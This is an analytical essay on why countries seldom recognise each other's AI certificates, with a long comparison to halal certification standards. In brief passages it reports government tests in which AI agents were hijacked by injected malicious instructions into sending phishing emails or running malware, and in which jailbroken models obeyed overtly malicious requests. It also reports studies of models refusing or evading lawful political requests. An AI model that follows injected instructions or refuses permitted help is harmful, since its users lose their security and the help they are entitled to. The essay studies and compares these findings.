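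Certifiers still act as if one accreditation is not enough. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies. It may have done this partly because it has local subsidiaries and because customers prefer an accreditation body they know. But BSI would have had less reason to collect and advertise the three accreditations if buyers everywhere treated them as interchangeable.

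The number of accredited certifiers is likely to grow. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has completed its trial programme for the standard and now handles applications as routine work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

Regulators are not parties to the arrangement, so they remain free to ignore it. In April 2026, Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) recommended a clause for governments to copy into their regulations, which they would not need if the arrangement already bound them. The clause would require certificates to come from certifiers whose accreditation body has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope".

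A regulator that adopted the clause for AI would still have to choose a standard for which the accreditation bodies already recognise one another. ISO/IEC 42001 would be an awkward choice for a regulator worried about a particular product, because certification to it does not show that any one system is safe.

Regulators also have a legitimate reason to hold back. If a foreign certifier makes a mistake, the regulator's own citizens suffer the harm, while the body that accredited the certifier may answer to another government. Under Article 6.1 of the TBT agreement, members are to weigh accreditation as evidence of competence, but they do not have to treat it as sufficient.

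### Mappings and trade clauses

Some governments have compared their frameworks without agreeing to accept each other's certificates. In October 2023, Singapore's IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a "crosswalk" mapping AI Verify, Singapore's testing kit, to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that groups AI risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

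The crosswalk matches items in Singapore's AI Verify with items in the American framework. A company that has documented its human oversight for AI Verify, for example, can find the American items on the same subject and reuse its paperwork. Singapore has since produced a similar comparison with ISO/IEC 42001.

This saves some effort but falls far short of mutual recognition. Neither framework has a pass mark or leads to an official certificate, so there is no verdict for the other country to accept. Matching items can also differ in depth. Two frameworks may both mention fairness, while one calls for a measured comparison between groups and the other only for a policy. A regulator would have to read the underlying evidence to find such differences.

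Trade agreements also contain only cautious commitments on AI. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later. The parties agree to "endeavour to promote" the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks for AI, taking internationally recognised principles into account. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom also provide for cooperation on AI governance. Such clauses give officials a reason to meet and compare rules but do not require Australia to accept an assessment made in Singapore. Some recent American trade deals contain firmer commitments on halal certificates than these agreements do on AI.

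### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have come closer to a shared practice in testing. Several have set up institutes to study and evaluate advanced AI, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Qiao and colleagues note that it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025.

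| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and performance in several languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on harmful requests in ten languages |
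| July 2025 | Largely the same group, with Singapore and the United Kingdom leading | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

In the first exercise, a small pilot, the three institutes found that minor differences in how they set up a test could change the result. Such differences can include the exact wording of the instructions or how software extracts the model's answer. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same published test without either making a mistake.

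In the second exercise, the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Japanese, Malay, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and better against some types of harm. The AI judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed. The teams concluded that translations needed to fit the local culture and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions.

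Given these results, a test in English is poor evidence of how a chatbot will treat people who write to it in Telugu, so an Indian regulator would have good reason to ask for more evidence. A foreign laboratory that relied on an AI judge would also need to show how often humans agreed with the judge in the language being tested.

The exercise is less useful for measuring how much testers differ. Teams contributed expertise in their own languages, so a gap between the French and Korean results could come from the model, the translation or the people marking the answers. To separate these causes, several teams would have to test the same model in the same language independently and compare their scores.

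The third exercise dealt with agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and use other software. Singapore led one part, on leaks and fraud, and the British institute led the other, on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on problems of method and played down the scores. An agent's result may depend on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and when the tester stops the run. If a report leaves these out, a foreign authority cannot tell what a low failure rate means.

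Qiao and colleagues make the broader point that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or set different tasks. They also report that in February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on how to run automated evaluations. Agreement on method would make foreign test reports easier to use, even if a government did not trust foreign verdicts. But the institutes' exercises were research, and taking part did not commit any regulator to accept another institute's findings. The models in the first two exercises are also well behind those now on sale.

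### What the 24-country study counted

The closest thing to an international count is a study by Qiao and colleagues for the World Internet Conference in November 2026. They rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, including "Mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, or at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" for that indicator.

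That sounds as if up to seven countries recognise foreign AI certificates. The study's appendix shows that the rating demands much less. The researchers looked for six facts about each country:

1. Its accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC recognition arrangement.
2. It has a regulatory cooperation agreement, memorandum or joint statement with another country that involves AI.
3. It has a mechanism that accepts cross-border disputes or complaints about AI.
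4. Since 2024, it has worked with other countries on an AI investigation, on enforcement or on sharing information.
5. Since 2024, its courts or officials have issued a decision about a foreign AI provider.
6. It has arrangements for reviewing the compliance or market access of cross-border AI services.

They then sorted the countries into five tiers.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | All six facts |
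| A | Facts 4 and 5, and either 3 or 6 |
| B | Fact 4 or 5 |
| C | Fact 3 or 6 |
| D | Too little for tier C |

Tiers S and A count as relatively stable. A country can reach tier A without having accepted any foreign certificates if its data protection authority has exchanged information about a chatbot with a foreign counterpart, has ruled against a foreign provider and accepts complaints from abroad. The only criterion that concerns the recognition of certification is whether the country's accreditation body has signed a recognition arrangement. That criterion matters only for tier S, and the arrangement does not have to cover AI.

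The scale can also mislead in the other direction. A country whose accreditation body had joined the worldwide arrangement, and whose government had signed an AI cooperation agreement, would land in tier D if none of the other four facts were true of it. That is a strange result for a study of certificates. The indicator measures whether a country can pursue AI problems across its borders, which is useful to know but different from whether it recognises other countries' certificates.

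The figure therefore cannot show how many countries recognise foreign AI certificates, and the true number could be zero. In a more relevant part of the study, the researchers checked whether each country's accreditation body covers certification of AI management systems. However, they published only a combined rating for a wider indicator, which also covers official evaluation schemes and supervision after deployment. More than 40 percent of countries did well on that indicator.

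## Where do countries' demands on AI rest on conflicting values?

A government may refuse a foreign AI certificate because it doubts the tester or because it disagrees about how AI should behave. Better testing can resolve doubts about the tester, but it can't always settle a disagreement about behaviour. To gauge how deep such a disagreement goes, one can ask whether two authorities that saw the same behaviour would both call it a failure.

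Countries' values can conflict over how a chatbot should describe a massacre, so that one country demands an answer that another forbids. Countries might agree that a hiring tool should not favour men but differ on how much bias to tolerate. They would agree that an AI agent should not hand its user's passwords to a thief.

| Kind of requirement | Examples in law | What a seller can do |
|---|---|---|
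| Shared aim, similar tests | Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on cybersecurity | Reuse much of the test evidence |
| Shared aim, different thresholds | Data protection laws; New York's bias audits; human oversight under the AI Act | Usually, build to the strictest rule |
| Conflicting demands | China's rule on "core socialist values"; the US rule on "truth-seeking" | Sell separate versions or leave a market |

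### Security and resistance to misuse

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter "their use, outputs or performance". Article 9 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI makes providers responsible for the security of information on their services. The wording differs, but engineers can use the same attacks to test much of what the two articles require.

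In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models. In one set of simulated attacks, testers tried to divert AI agents from their tasks with malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware within the simulation. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

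Chinese testers look for similar weaknesses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Qiao and colleagues, whose study was led from Beijing and Cambridge, want governments to coordinate such evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review.

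Rivalry still gives governments a reason to distrust each other's results. CAISI published its findings with a statement from the US commerce secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a sceptical regulator in Beijing or Brussels can repeat CAISI's attacks on them. Regulators can also agree that an agent should not steal its user's login details, even if their politics differ.

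### Privacy, bias and human oversight

The EU and China both restrict the use of personal data, but they differ on when a company may use it without consent. EU law allows this if the company has a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override. China's Personal Information Protection Law has no such general ground, though it permits reasonable use of information that people have made public. A developer that relied on legitimate interest for its training data might need another legal basis in China.

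Requirements for human oversight also differ. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires people to supervise high-impact AI but does not specify how many.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. New York's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit but sets no maximum gap between groups. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, required "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. Faveri and colleagues report that a task force was working on changes to the law in 2025.

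A seller can often build to the strictest rule and sell everywhere. Fairness can be an exception, because some definitions of fairness can't be met at the same time. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 50 men and 30 women, so it selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men. To equalise the rates, the tool would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women.

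A rule that requires equal selection rates can contradict one that requires equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex. If another country required such adjustments, no threshold could satisfy both countries' laws.

### What China requires models to say and refuse

Article 4 of China's interim measures requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also prohibits content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines "national unity and social stability" (quoted in Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

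Companies have to turn those phrases into test questions. The 2024 technical document that sets the pass marks described earlier sorts 31 risks into five classes. Eight risks come under core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Another nine concern discrimination. A company's question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others.

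Under those minimums, as few as 400 questions in a bank of 2,000 could concern core socialist values. If the test sample had the same mix, a model could get half of the questions on those values wrong, answer everything else acceptably and still reach the 90 percent pass mark.

The refusal test closes most of that gap. It draws on a separate bank of at least 500 questions, all about the same 17 risks, and has the stricter 95 percent pass mark. Another bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer. Some are about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss those subjects while staying within what is permitted.

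The Cyberspace Administration of China also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### American rules on ideological neutrality

The American rules govern what the federal government buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), limits agencies to large language models that follow two principles:

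- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. It also criticises a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. People of most political views could recognise those images as historically wrong, but they would agree less easily on whether systemic racism is a dogma or a finding of social science.

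*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, December 2025), guidance from the White House budget office, requires agencies to collect information from vendors but sets no pass mark. Agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, such as results from pairs of prompts on political topics or details of any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A company that had adjusted its model for China or the EU could have to disclose this, although the guidance does not treat the adjustment itself as a breach.

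If a vendor does not correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies have spent 2026 turning this into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, kept the two principles in a revised draft clause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the unbiased-AI terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its contract language at the start of October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, and it took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition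 rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The privacy group EPIC and its allies object that nobody has defined ideological neutrality, and that GSA's draft would let the government judge compliance by its own benchmarks. They fear that developers will adjust their models to please whichever administration is in power. A defender could reply that any buyer may choose what it buys, and that vendors can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give a model. The American rule also leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else, whereas China's applies to any generative AI service offered to the Chinese public. EPIC is right, though, that a foreign authority could learn little from a finding that a model is "neutral" if no published test supports it.

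### European bans and religious requirements

The EU's strongest value judgements concern what people may use AI for. For example, Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and it bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. Evidence played some part in these choices, since the Act's preamble cites doubts about the science behind emotion recognition. But the ban on emotion recognition at work and school would apply even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

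The AI Act also contains duties to protect fundamental rights. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, public bodies and some private users, such as banks that assess people's creditworthiness, must consider how a system could affect those rights before they first use it.

A European ban seldom contradicts another country's law. A company that sells emotion-recognition software to American employers can leave it out of its European product. The laws would contradict each other only if another country required the software. Even so, an American certificate for the American product would be useless in Europe, however good the testing was.

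Some Muslim-majority countries have rules that could affect what a chatbot says about religion. Article 6 of Saudi Arabia's cybercrime law punishes people who produce or transmit material that offends religious values or public morals. The law dates from 2007, but it could plausibly cover material produced with AI. In 2024 the Saudi AI authority and ICESCO, an organisation of Islamic countries, launched the non-binding Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World.

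Companies have also built products for religious users. The Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI in 2025 as a language model that follows Islamic law. The Saudi company Humain released an Arabic chatbot that year and promoted its grounding in Islamic culture and values.

A religious conformity mark for AI would need a written requirement, an assessor independent of the developer and a religious authority willing to endorse the result, so a company's own description of its product would not qualify. Islamic finance offers a partial precedent, because scholars certify investment services, including some that choose portfolios automatically. But those certificates cover the investments and offer little guidance on software that answers questions. It is unclear whether any religious body has certified an AI system in a way that meets all three conditions. To certify a chatbot, an Islamic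 body would have to decide how the chatbot should handle questions on which Islamic authorities disagree.

### How much models differ

CAISI's evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates are lower than that multiple might suggest. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

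CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because the questions changed.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

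The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not prove it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China and 24.0 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The gap was much smaller for American models, which refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in the democracy.

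The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests that criticised the government. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7 percent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. A tester who counted only outright refusals would miss evasions, such as advice to use official channels, which made up 23 percent of answers to the political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

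Researchers disagree about where such leanings come from. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model behaves. They described a conflict between two countries and made the model choose which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but with so few models this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

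Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced state media's influence on models through training data. They found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a widely available training dataset, and in almost 24 percent of those that mentioned some political leaders and institutions. They also trained an open model on just 6,400 government-scripted articles. Nearly 80 percent of the time, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

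Both explanations may be right, since the two teams measured different things. If Waight and colleagues are right, an American company could repeat the Chinese government's position without being subject to any Chinese rule. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Other studies caution against inferring a model's politics from its developer's home country. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries and found that American and Chinese models leaned the same way. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which used United Nations voting data, gives the same warning. On general ideology, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3 percent of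 models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political test.

These results are compatible with the wide gaps on Chinese politics, because models from different countries can share a general outlook and still differ on the few subjects that a government polices. Overall scores can hide these differences. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT and DeepSeek models all refused less than 4 percent of requests based on Wikipedia articles, but GPT-5's refusals clustered around political discourse and animosity, and DeepSeek's around subjects such as freedom of speech in China.

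### One question about Tiananmen Square

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened in and around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The table shows how three answers would probably fare, judging by the wording of the rules, though a regulator might decide otherwise.

| Answer | Public service in China | US federal contract | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed civilians, and the number of dead is disputed | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |
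| The chatbot declines to discuss it | Probably passes | Doubtful | Passes |
| The government rightly restored order, and reports of a massacre are false | May pass, though silence is safer | Fails | Passes |

An answer that gives the known facts and admits what is uncertain meets the American principle of truth-seeking, but in China it would probably count as harming the nation's image. A refusal avoids that problem, but an American agency could object that the model had not answered a factual question. A vaguer reply, such as "accounts differ", does not help much because it still raises the subject in China and treats well-documented killings as a matter of opinion.

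The EU column is lenient because the AI Act does not generally regulate what an ordinary chatbot says about history, though it requires the chatbot to make clear that it is a machine. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes this as a gap, since Europeans could receive Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. But Europe also limits some speech about the past. In Germany, the operator of a chatbot that denied the Holocaust could face criminal prosecution.

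The obvious solution is a separate version for each country. Chinese law allows this, because the interim measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer could put a political filter on its Chinese service and leave it off elsewhere. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes deleted its own answers on sensitive subjects, which suggests that part of the control is applied outside the model.

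Separate versions work less well when the restriction is in the model itself. Liu and colleagues point out that every copy others download and build on then carries the restriction. The Swedish agency found that developers who used Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded guidance. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a more hopeful case. A DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model researchers derived from it said that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

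Switching languages does not reliably avoid censorship either. Kimi K2 Thinking was far less censored in English, but *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

Separate national versions of an AI system can remove the legal conflict, but they require more certificates. Each authority would need evidence about the version sold in its territory, in the languages people use there. The moral disagreement would also remain. A user in Shanghai would still receive a different account of history from a user in Chicago, and someone who objects to the Chinese rule will not find it acceptable because a separate American version exists.

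### Whether safety can be separated from values

Some researchers treat safety as largely an engineering matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, concentrated on accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designer did not intend. People with opposed politics can study such failures together, because an agent that obeys a thief instead of its user, for example, has failed by the standards of both Beijing and Washington.

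The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the technical and moral parts of AI alignment are intertwined, because the way engineers build a system affects which values they can give it. Someone must also decide what counts as harm. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that whoever decides what a model should refuse also decides what help people may have, though people usually think of refusals as safety mechanisms. Governments also mix technical and moral questions. China's technical document lists subversion among its security risks, while CAISI presents censorship, alongside hijacking, as a possible risk to American national security.

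The engineering view is persuasive when every authority would count the same event as a failure, such as the theft of passwords. It is less persuasive for scores that depend on a list of forbidden requests. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could each report that a model refused 95 percent of harmful requests, even if one list was about making weapons and the other included organising a petition. A foreign authority would need to see the requests to interpret either score.

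## Why are there several halal standards, and what do they disagree about?

Muslim authorities agree on most of what Islamic law forbids people to eat. The main halal standards all exclude pork, blood, alcoholic drinks and animals that died before slaughter. They disagree mostly about industrial methods, such as whether a slaughterhouse may stun a chicken before killing it, whether a machine may cut its throat, and how much alcohol may remain in a soft drink.

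Islam has no central authority that could settle what is halal for all Muslims. Sunni Muslims, the large majority, have four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Shia Muslims have their own. The anthropologist Eva Nisa sees the variety of halal standards as a normal result of this history (*Global Halal Standardisation and Muslim Diversity*, Australian Institute of International Affairs). This history is only part of the explanation, since some of the sharpest disagreements are between countries that follow the same school or share a standard.

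### Who decides religious questions

**Malaysia** began issuing halal certification letters in 1974 and published its first standard, MS 1500, in 2000. The committees behind the 2019 edition included manufacturers, hotels and consumer groups, but they do not decide what Islamic law requires. Clause 3.10.1 of Standards Malaysia's *Makanan halal* (2021), the official Malay text, defines Islamic law as the law of the Shafi'i school, or of another Sunni school that the king or a state's ruler has approved. The halal authorities under clause 3.1.1 are Jakim (the federal Department of Islamic Development) and the states' Islamic councils. They also audit companies and issue the certificates.

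In **Indonesia**, the council of religious scholars, MUI, issued halal certificates until 2019, and its own institute, LPPOM, audited the companies. LPPOM also wrote the HAS 23000 series of halal requirements. A state agency, BPJPH, now runs the system and issues the certificates. Inspection bodies, including LPPOM, audit the companies, and religious scholars still rule on whether a product is halal. *Navigating Halal Certification Standards* (Hulwati, Fadhlan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move towards secular oversight, in contrast to Malaysia, where religious scholars oversee the whole procedure.

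The Gulf states share a standards body, GSO. Its *Halal Food* (2015), or GSO 2055-1, covers food from receipt to serving and refers to a separate text, GSO 993, for slaughter. Private or public certifiers audit companies, and official accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. Each state's religious authorities can still rule on disputed questions.

The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which has 57 member states, set up the standards institute SMIIC in 2010. SMIIC's food standard, OIC/SMIIC 1, relies on the commonly accepted rules of Islam "regardless of variations in different countries". National certifiers carry out the audits. The OIC has a council of jurists, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, but member states do not have to follow its opinions.

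Pakistan belongs to the OIC and has adopted its food standard with ten national changes. The Pakistani standards authority's *PS:3733-2022* (PSQCA, 2022) reprints the OIC text in full and gives a reason for each change, so it is unusually good evidence of why countries depart from a shared standard.

### Why stunning divides jurists

Large poultry plants usually hang birds by their legs from a moving line that carries their heads through electrified water. The shock makes them unconscious so they do not struggle or feel the cut. Some plants use a current that birds would recover from, while others, especially in Europe, use one strong enough to kill many of them.

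The Quran forbids eating animals that died from a blow, a fall, strangling or an attack by another animal. Clause 5.2.5 of OIC/SMIIC 1 applies this rule to stunning. An animal that dies from the shock counts as "fatally beaten", and cutting its throat afterwards cannot make it halal.

Jurists who allow stunning reason that an animal given a mild shock would wake up if nobody cut its throat, so the cut is what kills it. Many add that Islam requires people to spare animals needless pain.

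Jurists who forbid stunning often start from the same verse but worry about cases where no one can tell whether the animal was still alive when it was cut. Several birds pass through the electrified water bath at once, and a shock that one survives may kill another. Some also fear that stunned animals bleed less, and halal slaughter requires the blood to drain.

Part of this disagreement can be tested. A plant can take stunned birds off the line and count how many recover, and an inspector can measure how well carcasses bleed. But these tests can't determine how many dead birds in a thousand a religious authority should tolerate. They are also irrelevant to a rule like Pakistan's, which forbids stunning even when every bird survives.

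### One chicken in four systems

Suppose a Brazilian plant stuns its chickens with a shock they would recover from, then cuts their throats with a rotating blade operated by a Muslim.

In **Malaysia**, the rules on stunning are in a separate protocol for meat and poultry. MS 1500:2019 doesn't cover stunning, because that edition dropped the clause on slaughter and the related annex. According to a presentation by Jakim (2023), the stun must be reversible and must not kill the animal, and a Muslim checker must verify this. Jakim and the veterinary department also inspect each plant before they recommend listing it. The protocol still refers to the 2009 edition of MS 1500, which the 2019 edition cancelled.

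It is less clear whether Malaysia would accept the blade. Standards Malaysia's *Halal Food* (2004) had an annex on slaughtering poultry by machine, but Standards Malaysia's *MS 1500:2009* (2009) has annexes only on stunning and ritual cleansing. The 2019 edition defines halal slaughter as a Muslim's act of cutting the windpipe, gullet and main blood vessels with a sharp tool. It is unclear whether operating a blade counts as that act, so the plant would have to ask Jakim.

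Malaysia's rules on stunning have also changed. The 2004 edition of its halal standard removed mechanical and pneumatic stunning, which use a blow to the head, but the 2009 edition has a diagram showing where to place a pneumatic stunner, even though the country's main school of Islamic law had not changed.

**Indonesia** would probably accept the plant's stunning method. *Competing Global and Local Halal Standards* (Hakim and Amaliyah, 2024) cites a comparison of ten standards in which only Pakistan's ruled out stunning. MUI's 2009 fatwa on slaughter allows it if the animal loses consciousness only temporarily and suffers no permanent injury. Under the same fatwa, slaughter should be done by hand and without stunning as far as possible, so the plant's blade could be a problem.

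In the **Gulf**, the rules on stunning depend on the country. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has replaced GSO 993 with its own version, *Animal Slaughtering Requirements according to Islamic Rules* (2022), issued by its industry ministry, MOIAT. The UAE standard discourages stunning but permits it when necessary to calm the animals. A certifier must check that the birds die from bleeding, and the plant must discard carcasses that bleed too little or whose colour suggests the bird died earlier.

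The UAE also permits a mechanical blade. The operator must say God's name before starting it on each group of birds, and again after any interruption. A recording does not count. Workers next to the machine slaughter by hand any birds it misses and remove any whose heads it cuts off. The operator may be a Jew or a Christian, whereas the Malaysian and OIC standards require a Muslim.

The same chicken would have failed in Saudi Arabia, at least in 2021. Brand Spur (2021) reported that the Saudi ban on stunning poultry kept American chicken out. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both belong to GSO, which still lists GSO 993:2015 as current.

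Annex C of OIC/SMIIC 1 allows machine slaughter with a single steel blade, but it requires at least 180 seconds of bleeding and a label stating that a machine was used. It also forbids recorded prayers, as the UAE's rules do.

Clause 5.2.5 of the OIC standard forbids all stunning but makes an exception for an electric shock when it is "necessary and expedient", for instance to calm an animal that resists. Routinely stunning every bird on a line is hard to fit into that exception. The annex of recommended currents covers only mammals, from lambs (0.5 to 0.9 amperes for two to three seconds) to buffalo, but a note lets the plant validate its own settings. The *Guideline on Halal Certification Schemes for Halal Slaughter* (2025) from HAK, Turkey's halal accreditation body, requires certifiers to have written rules for checking a plant's stunning against the OIC standard, so HAK evidently expects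 some plants to stun.

| System | Reversible stun | Machine cut |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Accepted if a Muslim checker verifies it | Unclear from MS 1500 |
| Indonesia | Accepted on conditions | Doubtful, since MUI prefers slaughter by hand |
| UAE | Discouraged but allowed | Accepted on conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Rejected in 2021 | Makes no difference after a stun |
| OIC/SMIIC 1 | Doubtful as a routine | Accepted, with a label |

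A plant could avoid most of these problems by slaughtering unstunned birds by hand, much as an AI company can sometimes build to the strictest rule. But this takes more workers, and some countries prohibit slaughter without stunning. Denmark, for example, requires stunning even for religious slaughter, so a Danish plant could not legally supply Pakistan, which also bans stunning for imported meat.

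### Alcohol and gelatine

Clause 5.7 of OIC/SMIIC 1 prohibits "all products or beverages containing alcohol", even for cooking. Taken literally, this would exclude many ordinary foods, such as fruit juice and bread, which contain traces of alcohol from natural fermentation. National authorities have therefore had to decide which alcohol to prohibit.

MS 1500 bans impure substances, including liquor, in any quantity, but it defines liquor as a drink that intoxicates. In 2011 Malaysia's national fatwa committee allowed soft drinks with less than 1 percent alcohol if they were not made as liquor. It also allowed food with flavourings that contain alcohol, if the alcohol does not come from making liquor and is at most 0.5 percent of the final product. In 2018 Indonesia's MUI set the limit for fermented drinks at 0.5 percent. A naturally fermented soft drink with 0.7 percent alcohol could therefore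 be halal in Malaysia and forbidden in Indonesia, although the Shafi'i school predominates in both countries. The Gulf states limit alcohol residues in food through a separate regulation.

Pakistan instead judges alcohol by its source. Its annex treats alcohol from grapes or dates as impure, but not synthetic alcohol or alcohol from other natural sources. This follows a line of reasoning in the Hanafi school, which applies the Quran's ban on wine most strictly to drinks made from those fruits. According to PSQCA, SMIIC later drew a similar distinction in its standard on food additives.

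Jurists disagree about when a forbidden substance becomes permitted by turning into a different one, and gelatine is a disputed case. Manufacturers make it by treating skin or bones with acid or alkali and then heating them, which breaks down the protein collagen. Jurists broadly agree that wine becomes lawful when it turns into vinegar by itself. Many Hanafi and Maliki jurists extend this principle to other complete transformations, while the Shafi'i school limits it to a few cases. The OIC's Fiqh Academy ruled against pork gelatine in 1986, but a seminar of jurists and doctors in Kuwait concluded in 1995 that gelatine from the skin and bones of an impure animal is pure.

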